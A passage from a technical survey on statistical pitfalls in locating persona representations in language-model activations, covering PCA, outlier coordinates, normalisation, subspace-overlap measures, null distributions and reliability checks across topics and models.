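In the 101-coordinate example, each of the first 100 coordinates has a variance of 1 within each persona. The difference of 0.4 between the personas' averages adds 0.2² = 0.04 to each. The 101st coordinate has a variance of 20² = 400, so the total variance is 100 × 1.04 + 400 = 504. Along the persona direction u, the averages are 4 apart, so the variance is 1 + 2² = 5.

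| Direction | Share of variance in raw data | Share after z-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 101st coordinate | 79.4% | 1.0% |
| Persona direction u | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Each of the other 99 directions | 0.2% | 0.95% |

In the raw data, the first principal component is the 101st coordinate, and the two personas are completely mixed along it. A researcher who plotted only this component would conclude that the layer doesn't separate them, although u identifies the persona 98% of the time. Z-scoring gives every coordinate a variance of 1, which makes u the first component. Even then, u accounts for less than 5% of the variance, so a component with a small share can still identify the persona reliably.

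Estimates of dimensionality change even more. The participation ratio of the component variances is 1.6 for the raw data and 88 after z-scoring. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, used this ratio to compare eight models and found that it dips in the middle layers of all eight. Such a dip could mean that those layers represent fewer distinctions, but it would also appear if a few coordinates grew.

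### Centring, z-scoring and whitening

Centring subtracts the average vector from every activation. Without it, an offset that all activations share can hide the differences between them. If the offset has length 50 and is perpendicular to u, the two persona averages have a cosine similarity of 0.997 before centring and −1 after.

However, the centred values depend on the mix of examples. If 90% of the vectors come from persona A, the overall average lies 0.4 from A's average and 3.6 from B's, so B appears to depart much further from neutral than A does. The imbalance also reduces the variance that the persona difference adds along u from 4 to 1.44. Subtracting the average of a separate neutral set avoids the first problem, and balancing the groups avoids both.

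Z-scoring corrects for outlier coordinates but can hide a persona that occupies a single coordinate. Suppose the persona affects only the 101st coordinate and shifts it by 80, which is again four standard deviations. This coordinate has 95% of the variance in the raw data. After z-scoring, it has the same variance as every other coordinate, so PCA no longer singles it out. Z-scoring followed by PCA favours directions that many coordinates share, so it biases the comparison between a fixed coordinate set and a spread-out direction toward the spread-out direction.

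Z-scoring also works only along the native axes. If we randomly rotate the original example first, the noisy direction contributes to every new coordinate. After z-scoring, that direction typically still has a little over half of the variance and remains the first component.

Whitening goes further than z-scoring. It rotates the data onto its principal components and divides each one by its standard deviation, so every direction has a variance of 1. The personas in the example are still four within-persona standard deviations apart along u, but PCA can no longer rank u above any other direction. Whitening by the variation within each persona solves this because u keeps a variance of 5 while every other direction has a variance of 1. This method requires persona labels.

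With few examples, whitening can erase the structure in the data. After centring, 200 vectors span at most 199 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3 8B. If they span all 199, whitening them within those dimensions puts every vector at the same distance from every other, whatever the model represents. Researchers can reduce this problem by adding a constant to the variances before dividing by their square roots, but the result then depends on the constant.

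### Outlier coordinates in similarity measures

Measures of distance and similarity have the same weakness as PCA. In the example, the average squared distance is 1,000 between two vectors of the same persona and 1,016 between two vectors of different personas, and the 101st coordinate contributes 800 to each figure.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this problem in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed to the average similarity between randomly chosen tokens. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of this average. In a late layer of BERT, removing one coordinate produced similarities that explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones.

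Setting coordinates to zero one at a time in GPT-2 and XLNet showed that the ones that dominated similarity had very little effect on the predicted words. The values of these coordinates depended strongly on whether the token was a full stop or came first in the text.

The study also shows how outlier coordinates can distort a comparison of layers. Earlier work had found that similarities in the final layers hardly matched human judgements of word similarity, which suggested that those layers represented meaning less well. After z-scoring, the final layers matched human judgements about as well as the middle ones, so the outliers had obscured information that was already there.

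The problem persists in recent models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compared cosine similarity with rank-based measures in nineteen text encoders and found, by removing outlier coordinates, that those coordinates drove the gap between the two. Among generative models, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that the largest activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama 3 8B. Models with large values in the middle layers needed only one or two components there to reach 50–90% of the variance, while models like Llama 3 8B needed hundreds at every depth. A PCA of raw activations is therefore riskier in some Qwen models than in the model that Cintas and colleagues searched.

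An outlier can also be essential to a model without carrying information about the text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting four huge values in Llama 2 7B to zero cut its average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Fixing the same values at their averages changed almost nothing, so the model depends on their size but makes little use of how they vary.

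### Which layer separates personas best?

To choose a layer for their coordinate search, Cintas and colleagues applied PCA to each persona's matching and non-matching statements together and measured how well the two groups separated among the components. They used four measures:

- The *centroid distance* is the distance between the centres of the two groups.
- The *silhouette score* compares a point's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the other group, b. It is the average of (b − a) ÷ max(a, b), and 1 is the best possible score.
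- The *Davies–Bouldin score* divides the spread of the two groups by the distance between their centres, so lower is better.
- The *Calinski–Harabasz score* divides the variation between groups by the variation within them, adjusted for sample size, so higher is better.

The table gives the ranges across personas for layer 1 (the first above the input) and layer 31 (the last).

| Model | Centroid distance, layer 1 → 31 | Silhouette, layer 1 → 31 | Davies–Bouldin, layer 1 → 31 |
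|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 14 personas | 0.37–0.48 → 26.8–28.2 | 0.50–0.69 → 0.77–0.82 | 0.47–0.94 → 0.25–0.35 |
| Mistral, 14 personas | 0.06–0.14 → 4.2–8.0 | 0.24–0.53 → 0.17–0.33 | 0.50–1.75 → 1.10–2.14 |
| Granite, 9 personas | 0.25–0.34 → 16–19 | 0.42–0.56 → 0.59–0.64 | 0.68–0.93 → 0.55–0.68 |
| Granite, 5 personas | 0.24–0.28 → 2,074–27,948 | 0.48–0.54 → 0.99–1.00 | 0.62–0.96 → 0.00 |

In Llama 3, every measure favours the last layer. In Mistral, centroid distance favours the last layer for all fourteen personas, while the silhouette and Davies–Bouldin scores favour layer 1 for all fourteen. The Calinski–Harabasz score favours the last layer for nine personas and layer 1 for four, with one tie.

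The measures disagree because only centroid distance depends on the size of the activations. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so its values tend to grow with depth. If every activation became fifty times as large, the centroid distance would also grow fifty-fold, but the groups would overlap as much as before. For agreeableness in Mistral, the distance grew about 49-fold between the two layers. Multiplying the distance by the Davies–Bouldin score gives the spread of the groups, which grew about 124-fold, so the groups overlapped more in the later layer. In Llama 3, the distance for agreeableness grew 68-fold and the spread only about 30-fold, so separation relative to spread roughly doubled.

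### Could extreme values explain the Granite results?

In Granite, the last-layer distances for openness, virtue ethics, utilitarianism, conservatism and liberalism are more than a hundred times those for the other personas. Extreme activations may explain this. Featherless' *granite-7b-base* (2024) describes the base model as a replica of Llama 2 7B's architecture, and IBM's *granite-7b-instruct* repository lists the same architecture family for the version that Cintas and colleagues used. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found activation values of up to about 2,600 on the first token of a text and on the first full stop or line break. *House of Cards* (2024) reported that the full stop keeps its extreme values even when a special start token comes first. A statement whose last token is its first full stop could therefore have a very large activation vector.

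Nobody has tested this explanation in Granite, and it doesn't fit perfectly. In Llama 2 7B, the extreme values stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. They are also about a tenth of the size needed to produce the two largest distances, 21,283 and 27,948.

The silhouette scores are a further problem, because a score of 0.99 would require nearly every statement in one group to shift by the same huge amount. If only a few matching statements had extreme values, the rest of their group would lie far from them and close to the non-matching statements, and the average silhouette would be near 0.

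The numbers make more sense if one "group" is a single extreme statement and the other contains all the rest. Dividing the centroid distance by the square root of the Calinski–Harabasz score then gives the approximate spread of the remaining statements. This spread is about 11 for openness (2,074 ÷ √37,133), 12 for liberalism and 13 for utilitarianism, similar to the spread of about 10 for agreeableness, which has no extreme values. This pattern would arise if the scores described clusters that an algorithm had found, not the labelled groups, but Cintas and colleagues write that they treated the labelled groups as the clusters.

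Some of the Llama 3 results also suggest this. The centroid distances in the last layer are almost identical for all fourteen personas, even though the personas differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. For neuroticism, the Calinski–Harabasz score and the share of variance that PCA kept imply that the split between the two groups accounts for more than half of the layer's variance. K-means should find such a split easily, but its precision was only 0.63. The groups may instead reflect something that all the datasets share, such as whether a statement ends in punctuation.

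We can't settle this from the published tables, but we could by recalculating the scores with the persona labels. Until someone does, the layer comparison is weak evidence about where personas are clearest. The decision to search the last layer depends on these scores, but Deep Scan's precision and recall don't, because Cintas and colleagues checked them against the labels.

### How much variance is enough?

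Many analyses keep enough components to account for a fixed share of the variance, often 90% or more. This is safe only if the discarded components contain nothing relevant. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) tested that assumption for languages. In certain layers of Qwen3 and SmolLM3, two components accounted for 98% of the variance.

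The researchers trained classifiers to identify which of ten languages a token came from. In the layers where this concentration occurred, accuracy fell to chance (10%) when the classifier used the main components but was 96–99% when it used only the discarded ones. One published measure of how much languages share a representation uses only the main components. Sharing in these models was extensive by that measure, partly because discarding the other components had removed the information that distinguishes the languages.

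The same mistake could occur in a persona study. If PCA discarded the directions that separate conservative from liberal statements, the two would appear to occupy the same location. Holmström and colleagues did not study personas, but their check is easy to reuse by training one classifier on the components that PCA keeps and another on those it discards. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, since the split between the two types of model persisted at 90%.

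### Does high variance mean that the model uses a direction?

PCA measures how much activations vary along a direction, but a direction's effect on the output also depends on how heavily later layers weight it. If a later layer gives the 101st coordinate a weight of 0.01 and u a weight of 1, the typical variation it receives is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 from the 101st coordinate and √5, or about 2.2, from u. The 101st coordinate therefore has about a tenth of u's effect, despite having eighty times its variance.

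Even among features the model uses, variance is not a reliable guide to importance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained a small network to compute an easy feature and a hard one. The network identified the easy feature perfectly with only the top two principal components, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept.

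Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed why such losses can go unnoticed. They trained small transformers to match brackets, then kept only a few main components of the vectors that attention uses. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

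A similar gap appeared in models that complete computer code. With one attention head simplified, the model matched the original's predictions for repeated words 75% of the time in the programming language it was trained on, but as little as 61% in others. By analogy, a few persona components might explain a model's answers to the prompts used to find those components, but miss what matters in a new conversation. The experiments used models with at most four layers, so the size of the gap in a large model is unknown.

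In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Nelson Guda studied eighteen larger models, starting for each prompt from the direction that most directly increases the predicted token's score. In the ten instruction-tuned models, this direction was 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variance, on average over the layers. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular, at about 89 degrees from any one axis and about 87 degrees from a ten-dimensional subspace. The angles therefore show that PCA is unlikely to find the prediction direction, but they don't show that the model keeps it away from high-variance directions.

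Guda's interventions are more informative. Disrupting the low-variance remainder of an early layer changed the next-token probabilities 50 to 1,000 times as much as disrupting either of two small high-variance subspaces. The remainder contains thousands of directions, so each one may matter little, but together they are clearly necessary for the output. An analysis that keeps only the top components leaves them out.

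### Averages, samples and prompts

Averaging answers before PCA removes much of the variation unrelated to persona. Suppose many characters each resemble either A or B from the 101-coordinate example, and we average each character's answers into one vector. The difference between personas stays the same, but the variance from independent noise is divided by the number of answers averaged.

| Vectors averaged per character | Persona direction's share of raw variance |
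|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 1,200 | 91% |

Lu and colleagues averaged 1,200 answers per role, so the few components they found understate how many ways individual answers vary. Averaging is reasonable for comparing characters, but it would hide a trait that takes different forms in different answers, such as extraversion that appears as talkativeness in some and boldness in others.

The number of examples matters too, because PCA can mistake noise for structure. Suppose a layer had 4,096 independent coordinates with equal noise, and two personas were four standard deviations apart along one direction. The personas would then add 4 times the noise variance along that direction. According to random matrix theory, PCA can detect the direction only if they add more than √(4,096/n) times the noise variance, where n is the number of vectors. With 200 vectors, the number Cintas and colleagues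 describe for each PCA, the threshold is about 4.5, so the first component would be almost unrelated to the persona direction. With 600 vectors, the first component would have a cosine similarity of about 0.46 with the true direction. Real coordinates are correlated, which lowers the number of examples needed. Repeating PCA on separate samples would show whether a component is stable.

The standard deviations that Cintas and colleagues report don't provide this check. They describe five runs, each with 100 randomly chosen statements per group, but the Calinski–Harabasz score for agreeableness in Llama 3's last layer was 3,264.5 with a standard deviation of 0.002. New random samples would almost certainly make the score vary much more, so the runs probably used the same statements.

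PCA can find only the differences present in its prompts, so more examples won't help if they are all alike. Guda compared three prompt sets: 224 short questions that repeated the same content in different wording, 96 story openings, and 84 prompts ranging from code to Japanese text. For each set, Guda measured how tightly activations cluster in different parts of the stream. Ordering by variance alone preserved 80% of the contrast between those parts for the reworded questions, 71% for the story openings and 46% for the diverse prompts.

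The two methods also grouped directions differently, so the choice of ordering may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a PCA that works on uniform persona statements may miss more of the structure in ordinary conversations.

### Methods that use labels, sparsity or neighbours

Supervised methods avoid some of these problems by finding differences between labelled groups directly. The simplest method is to take the difference of the groups' averages. Linear discriminant analysis also divides by the variation within groups, so it gives little weight to a noisy coordinate like the 101st. In the simulated layer with 4,096 coordinates, the difference of averages has a cosine similarity of about 0.40 with the true persona direction with 200 vectors and 0.61 with 600, better than PCA both times.

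But supervised methods can also find differences that don't exist. If we randomly split 200 noise vectors from the same layer into two groups and project them onto the difference between the groups' averages, the groups appear about nine standard deviations apart. The gap disappears when we project new noise vectors onto the same direction. So if a plot shows clear separation in the data used to compute a persona vector, that is no evidence that the vector works.

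Sparse methods add a penalty that sets most coordinate weights to zero. They are useful if a persona occupies only a few coordinates, but they return a short list of coordinates even when it doesn't, because the penalty determines the list's length. The list therefore needs the same checks as Deep Scan's coordinate sets, including a comparison with rotated axes.

t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear methods for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. t-SNE turns distances into the probability that two points are neighbours, then arranges the points on a page so that their neighbour probabilities are as similar as possible. UMAP does something similar with a network of nearest neighbours. Both can reveal curved groups that PCA would flatten. They focus on preserving neighbourhoods, so the gaps between groups and the sizes of groups can be misleading.

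They usually start from ordinary distances, so outlier coordinates can distort their plots as well. They can also miss a clear linear difference. If we remove the 101st coordinate from the example, the average squared distance is 200 within a persona and 216 between personas, but individual squared distances vary by about 28. The silhouette score is only about 0.04 in all 100 remaining dimensions, compared with 0.7 along u alone. Even a good plot doesn't show where a persona is in the layer, since the plot's axes don't correspond to fixed directions there.

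### Errors and checks

| Choice | Error it invites | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | An outlier coordinate hides the persona | List the coordinates with the most variance and repeat after z-scoring |
| Centring on the whole dataset | The commonest persona looks neutral | Balance the groups or subtract a separate neutral average |
| Z-scoring | A persona in a single coordinate stops standing out | Compare with the raw data |
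| Whitening | With few examples, all vectors become equally distant | Compare the number of vectors with the number of dimensions |
| Raw distance between layers | Larger activations look like better separation | Divide by the spread within groups and test a classifier on new examples |
| A variance threshold | The persona lies in the discarded components | Train a classifier on those components |
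| Averaging answers first | A persona seems to need too few directions | Repeat on individual answers |
| A small sample | A component consists mostly of noise | Repeat on separate samples |
| Similar prompts | The components describe the prompts | Test them on different kinds of prompt |
| Supervised methods | Random groups look far apart | Shuffle the labels and test on new examples |
| Sparse methods | The persona seems to occupy few coordinates | Compare with all coordinates and with rotated axes |
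| t-SNE or UMAP | Gaps in a plot look like real distances | Change the settings and measure separation in the original space |

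## How can one test whether two measurements found the same place?

Many of these checks produce a second set of coordinates, direction or subspace, and one then has to decide whether it matches the first. Raw agreement can mislead, because two large sets of coordinates overlap a lot by chance, and two noisy estimates of the same direction can look almost unrelated. So a test has to establish how much agreement to expect if the two places are unrelated, and how much if they are identical.

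### Measures of overlap

If sets A and B are drawn at random from a layer's d coordinates, they share |A||B|/d coordinates on average. Two random sets of 1,200 coordinates out of 4,096 would share about 352, with a standard deviation of 13.

If two such sets actually share 600, their Jaccard index, which is the shared coordinates divided by all those in either set, is 600/1,800 = 0.33. That sounds low, but chance alone would give 0.17. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes Kuncheva's index, which subtracts the chance level. If both sets have k coordinates and share o of them, it is

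KI = (o − k²/d) ÷ (k − k²/d).

Chance gives 0 and identical sets give 1. Here the index is 0.29.

Two sets of neurons can carry the same information even if they overlap little. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of false medical answers, picked the 50 most informative neurons under each of two activation measures. The two lists shared between one and four neurons, yet they detected the false answers about equally well.

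The usual measure of how closely two unit vectors u and v align is their cosine similarity, u·v. In a space with d dimensions, the squared cosines between v and any d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the average squared cosine with a random direction is 1/d. Random cosines therefore have a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 when d is 4,096. A cosine of 0.10 between two persona vectors is more than six standard deviations from the random average of zero. But only 0.10², or 1%, of one vector's squared length lies along the other, so their directions are far from the same.

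Comparing subspaces takes several angles. Find the direction in one subspace and the direction in the other that are closest together, and measure the angle between them. Then find the closest pair at right angles to the first pair, and so on. These are the principal angles. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span two rank-k subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the angles, and the mean squared cosine is

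overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_k) ÷ k.

It equals 1 if the subspaces coincide and, as *Keep It CALM* (2026) notes, averages k/d for random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. For two random planes in 4,096 dimensions, the average is about 0.0005.

Suppose two persona planes share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular. Their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees, so the overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Two planes with both angles at 45 degrees also have an overlap of 0.5, although they share no direction. Reporting both angles distinguishes the two cases.

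Without the chance level, it is hard to tell whether an overlap is small. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) describes an overlap of about 0.19 between ten-dimensional subspaces for sentiment and political leaning as low. It is low compared with 1, but in a layer with 4,096 dimensions it would be nearly eighty times the chance level of 0.0024. If researchers don't centre the activations first, the average activation will usually be the leading direction in both subspaces, and this shared direction alone adds about 0.1 to the overlap.

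One can also test the measure on artificial data with a known overlap. In *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how models represent words, the measured overlap stayed near chance when the researchers made two effects perpendicular. When they built in an overlap, the measure detected it in 89% of runs with 2,048 dimensions.

### Why random directions are too easy to beat

The chance levels above assume that all directions are equally likely, but activations are far from evenly spread across directions. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the activations of two randomly chosen tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 in one late layer of XLNet. Vectors computed from such activations will often point in similar directions even if they have nothing to do with a persona.

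Suppose two teams in the 101-coordinate example each draw a separate sample, shuffle the persona labels and compute a "persona vector". The vectors are meaningless, but the noisy 101st coordinate dominates both, so their cosine will typically be about 0.5 in absolute value. The formula for random directions predicts 1/√101, or about 0.10.

If two vectors are drawn at random with the data's own covariance, the standard deviation of their cosine is roughly 1/√PR, where PR is the participation ratio of the variances along the principal components. For a layer with 4,096 coordinates and a participation ratio of 25, this is 0.2, compared with 0.016 for uniformly random directions. A cosine of 0.3 would then be only 1.5 standard deviations from zero, rather than 19.

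Shuffling the labels gives a null distribution that reflects the structure of the data, but this method also has a weakness. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) computed a steering vector in Qwen3-14B from 128 pairs of texts about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They compared it with 320 control directions of each of three kinds.

| Control directions | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
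|---|---|---|
| Random in the whole space | 0.014 | 0% |
| Random within the top eight principal components | 0.34 | 8% |
| Rebuilt after randomly swapping labels within pairs | 0.58 | 25% |

The middle row would be 1/√8, or 0.35, if the real vector lay entirely within the eight components, so most of the vector lies within them. The last row is high because swapping labels doesn't remove a difference that all pairs share. If every pair differs by the same vector m, random swaps produce a sum of +m and −m terms, which is usually a shorter copy of m pointing in either direction. Scaling it to length one hides that it is shorter. Using more pairs doesn't help, because the spread depends on how much of a typical pair's difference lies along the average difference.

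Luo and colleagues stress that this doesn't invalidate the shuffling test, but it does mean the controls are often close to the real direction. One remedy is to compare something that shuffling does reduce, such as the vector's length before scaling or its accuracy on new examples. Another is to swap the labels in exactly half the pairs, so that any difference they all share cancels. A later experiment in the same paper did this by swapping eight pairs in every block of 16.

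For subspaces, neuroscientists developed a null based on the data's covariance. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, asked whether monkeys' neurons use the same subspace to prepare a reach as to carry it out. Their alignment index is the variance that the top ten components of one condition capture in the other, divided by the most that any ten directions could capture there:

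A = trace(DᵀCD) ÷ (σ₁ + … + σ₁₀).

Here the columns of D are the ten components from one condition, C is the covariance of the other, and the σs are C's ten largest variances. The researchers computed the index for 10,000 pairs of random subspaces drawn to follow the covariance of all their recordings. The real index was close to zero and lower than the index for these random pairs, so the two subspaces were more separate than expected by chance. A persona study could use the same null to test for unusually high or low overlap.

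Neither null rules out that the two measurements agree because both picked up something other than the persona. Checking for this requires measuring an unrelated concept in the same way, with equally varied material. Nadaf compared reckless and careful speakers in four domains, then repeated the procedure for writing style and for topic. An early version used the same formal–casual pair of prompts in every domain, which made the style subspaces nearly identical for reasons unrelated to personas. The final version used twelve variants of each contrast. Even then, the style subspaces agree strongly across domains, because a contrast such as formal–casual is much the same in medicine as in code. Nadaf therefore also measured how much of the persona subspace lies inside the style subspace, which is a better test of whether the two are distinct.

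A shared component can also make different concepts look alike. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of refusal, such as refusals over copyright and over deception. The subspaces for these refusals overlapped heavily until the researchers removed the two components most closely tied to the decision to refuse or comply. The overlaps then ranged from low to high. Persona datasets that all contrast "would endorse" with "would not endorse" could similarly share a component.

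### How noise limits agreement

Low overlap between two measurements is evidence that they found different places only if the overlap could have been higher. One can test this by repeating the extraction on two halves of the same dataset. The overlap between the halves estimates how reliable the measurement is, and measurements from two different topics can't be expected to overlap more than measurements from two samples of one topic.

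Suppose an estimated persona vector is the true difference v plus independent noise with an average squared length of E. Two separate samples then have a cosine of about

r = |v|² ÷ (|v|² + E).

In the earlier simulated layer, which has 4,096 equally noisy coordinates, |v|² is 4² = 16 and E is 2 × 4,096/n, where n is the number of statements per persona. Substituting these values gives r = n/(n + 512).

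| Statements per persona in each sample | Cosine if the true directions are identical | Cosine if the true directions have a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

With 300 statements per persona, a cosine of 0.37 between two topics would be perfect agreement. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) sets out the corresponding correction for correlations, which also works for these cosines. If r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, then

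observed agreement = true agreement × √(r₁r₂).

Dividing 0.18 by 0.37 gives the true value of 0.5, apart from rounding. Each half contains only half the data, so the full dataset is more reliable than the comparison of halves suggests. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates its reliability as 2r/(1 + r), which gives 0.54 when r is 0.37. When reliability is very low, the correction divides one noisy number by another, so collecting more data is safer.

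Real persona vectors can stabilize with much less data than in this simulation, because the noise isn't equally large in every direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested 36 datasets from the collection that Cintas and colleagues took their persona statements from. For each dataset, Braun computed vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat from subsets of 15 to 150 pairs and compared them with a vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

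These figures overstate the agreement between independent samples, because each subset was part of the 500 pairs. Even if the pairs contained only noise, the direction computed from 100 of them would have a cosine of about √(100/500), or 0.45, with the direction computed from all 500. After correcting for this overlap, a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to about 0.76 between two separate samples of 100. Convergence was generally faster for behaviours that were easier to steer.

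Even lists of features selected from two halves of the same dataset may overlap only partly, which limits how much overlap to expect with a new dataset. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) selected the 15 model features that best predicted brain activity, then repeated the selection on each half of its sentences. The two halves' lists shared 11 features, so an overlap of 11 with a new dataset's list would be as much agreement as one could hope for.

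A plot of agreement against sample size makes all this visible:

1. For each of several sample sizes, draw two non-overlapping samples from the same topic and measure their agreement.
2. Do the same with one sample from each of two topics.
3. Repeat both steps with shuffled labels.
4. Repeat the random draws, perhaps 25 times, and plot the averages and their spread as three curves.

If the place is the same in both topics, the one-topic and two-topic curves rise together. If it differs, the two-topic curve levels off below the one-topic curve. If the one-topic curve is still close to the shuffled-label curve at the largest sample size, one can't tell from the data whether the place is the same.

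### The tests in order

The following tests need only recorded activations. They can show where persona information is, but testing whether the model uses it requires interventions.

The first step is to build contrasts that differ in persona and as little else as possible, since no later statistic can fully repair a confounded dataset. *From Representations to Behaviors* pairs high-trait and low-trait reactions to the same situation, with 500 pairs per trait. Nadaf's contrast is stricter. The model writes an answer under a neutral prompt, then processes that answer twice, once after a description of a reckless writer and once after a description of a careful one. The program checks that the answer's tokens are identical both times. The two descriptions still differ in wording and sometimes in length. The method also measures only what the model has been told about the writer, so it can't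 replace contrasts in which the text itself expresses the persona.

The next step is to hold out whole topics and wordings, so that a direction for taxation can't pass as one for conservatism. Both members of a matched pair should stay on the same side of the split. Rewording the texts is a useful partial test. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, the feature selected for neuroticism was active on 322 of the high-trait texts and 48 of the low-trait ones, a gap of 274. After another model reworded the texts, the gap fell to 151. For conscientiousness, it rose slightly, from 316 to 329. The researchers count all five features as robust because every gap stayed above their cut-off of 80, but the gap for neuroticism shrank by almost half. Some loss is normal when researchers have chosen a feature for its performance on the original texts.

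Then repeat the extraction on separate samples to find the ceiling, and compare agreement across topics with it. If the directions for different topics disagree, check whether they lie in a common subspace. Build a subspace U from all topics but one and calculate how much of the remaining topic's vector v it captures:

captured share = |Uᵀv|² ÷ |v|².

On average, a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional layer captures k/d of a random direction's squared length. The most it can capture of the measured direction v is roughly v's reliability, because it can't capture the noise in v. In the simulated layer with 100 statements per persona, even a perfect subspace would capture only about 16% of v's squared length.

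Claims about coordinates need a further test, the rotation control, which does not require running the model again. One can z-score the stored activations to limit the influence of outlier coordinates, multiply them all by the same random rotation matrix, and repeat the whole search on the new axes. The comparison between the original and rotated axes should cover the size of the selected set, its accuracy on new statements, and its stability between samples.

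Suppose a persona occupies ten of 4,096 equally noisy coordinates and separates the groups by four standard deviations. Those ten coordinates identify the persona 98% of the time, but after a random rotation, the best ten identify it only about 63% of the time. If the persona were instead a single randomly oriented direction, the best ten coordinates would identify it about 63% of the time both before and after the rotation. Rotation preserves angles, so comparing results before and after it can't test whether two directions or subspaces match.

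The number of rotations limits how strong the evidence can be. If the native axes beat all ten rotations, the p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 rotations. De Varda and colleagues used ten per condition, but their main evidence was that the same advantage appeared across twelve models. Nadaf faced a similar limit when shuffling persona and style labels among eight subspaces, because four labels of each kind can be assigned in only 70 ways.

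The last test compares how well k coordinates, k directions and the full vector predict the persona on held-out topics. The coordinates and directions must be chosen using only the training data. The test also needs random coordinate sets of the same size as a baseline, as *NeuroActiSep* (2026) shows for neurons that predict factual errors. *NeuroActiSep* drew 250 random sets for each size from 4 to 256 neurons, each with the same number of neurons per layer as the selected set. The selected neurons beat the random average up to a size of 64 in a Mistral model and, by a small margin, up to 128 in a Llama model. Above those sizes, random sets did about as well as the selected neurons, which suggests that the information is spread over many neurons.

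An ordinary linear classifier can't show that a trait takes more than one direction, because it adds up the k directions it uses with fixed weights, and the result is itself one direction. In the earlier example of talkative and bold extraverts, the best single direction is right about 92% of the time, while a rule that checks for a high value on either of the two directions is right about 97%. A nonlinear classifier can learn such a rule, as can separate classifiers for the different forms of a trait.

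### Which results support which hypothesis

| Pattern of results | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The same few coordinates return in new samples and topics. They predict about as well as the full vector, the other coordinates predict poorly, and equally small sets fail after rotation. | A fixed coordinate set |
| Directions from different topics agree up to the ceiling. One direction predicts as well as the full vector, even with a nonlinear classifier, and no small coordinate set does. | One direction |
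| One direction is not enough, but a few are. A subspace from some topics captures the directions of new topics up to their reliability. | A subspace of several directions |
| Agreement is high within each context and low between contexts, although the contrasts are well matched. A subspace from some contexts fails on new ones. | No constant place |
| A selected coordinate set predicts well, but there is no rotation control. | A tie between a coordinate set, one direction and a subspace |
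| Persona vectors agree across topics, but nobody has looked for further directions or rotated the axes. | A tie between the same three |
| Coordinate lists change between samples, while the persona vectors agree. | One direction or a subspace, still tied |
| Two topics give reliable but different directions, and there are no other topics to test. | A tie between a subspace and no constant place, unless one direction reflects the topic itself |
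| Agreement is low even between two samples of the same topic. | A tie between all four until there are more data |

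## Does a persona's location hold across topics, prompts and models?

A direction found with one set of prompts may be specific to those prompts rather than to the persona. Several studies from 2026 tested whether persona features stay in the same place when the topic, the character or the model changes. Subspaces for one persona contrast overlap strongly across topics, but the vector for a trait seems to change with the character the model is playing. These findings are compatible because a direction can change within a fixed subspace.

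### One contrast in four domains

Nadaf varied the topic but used the same text for both personas. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers, answered twelve questions each on medicine, finance, sports and code. As described earlier, it then processed each answer as the work of a reckless writer and of a careful one. Nadaf averaged the difference in activations over the answer's tokens at each of 24 middle layers. This gave 12 × 24 = 288 difference vectors per topic, and Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of their squared length.

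Nadaf did the same for the style and topic contrasts. Then, for each type of contrast, Nadaf merged the four domains' subspaces into a single core of eight directions.

| Contrast | Average overlap between domains | Typical angle between domains | Overlap of its core with the persona core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | 45° | – |
| Style | 0.801 | 25° | 0.182 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 50° | 0.097 |

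Two random rank-4 subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space overlap by 4/5,120, or 0.00078, on average. The average persona overlap between domains is 657 times that. All six pairs of domains fall between 0.479 and 0.545, so the high average doesn't come from one unusually similar pair.

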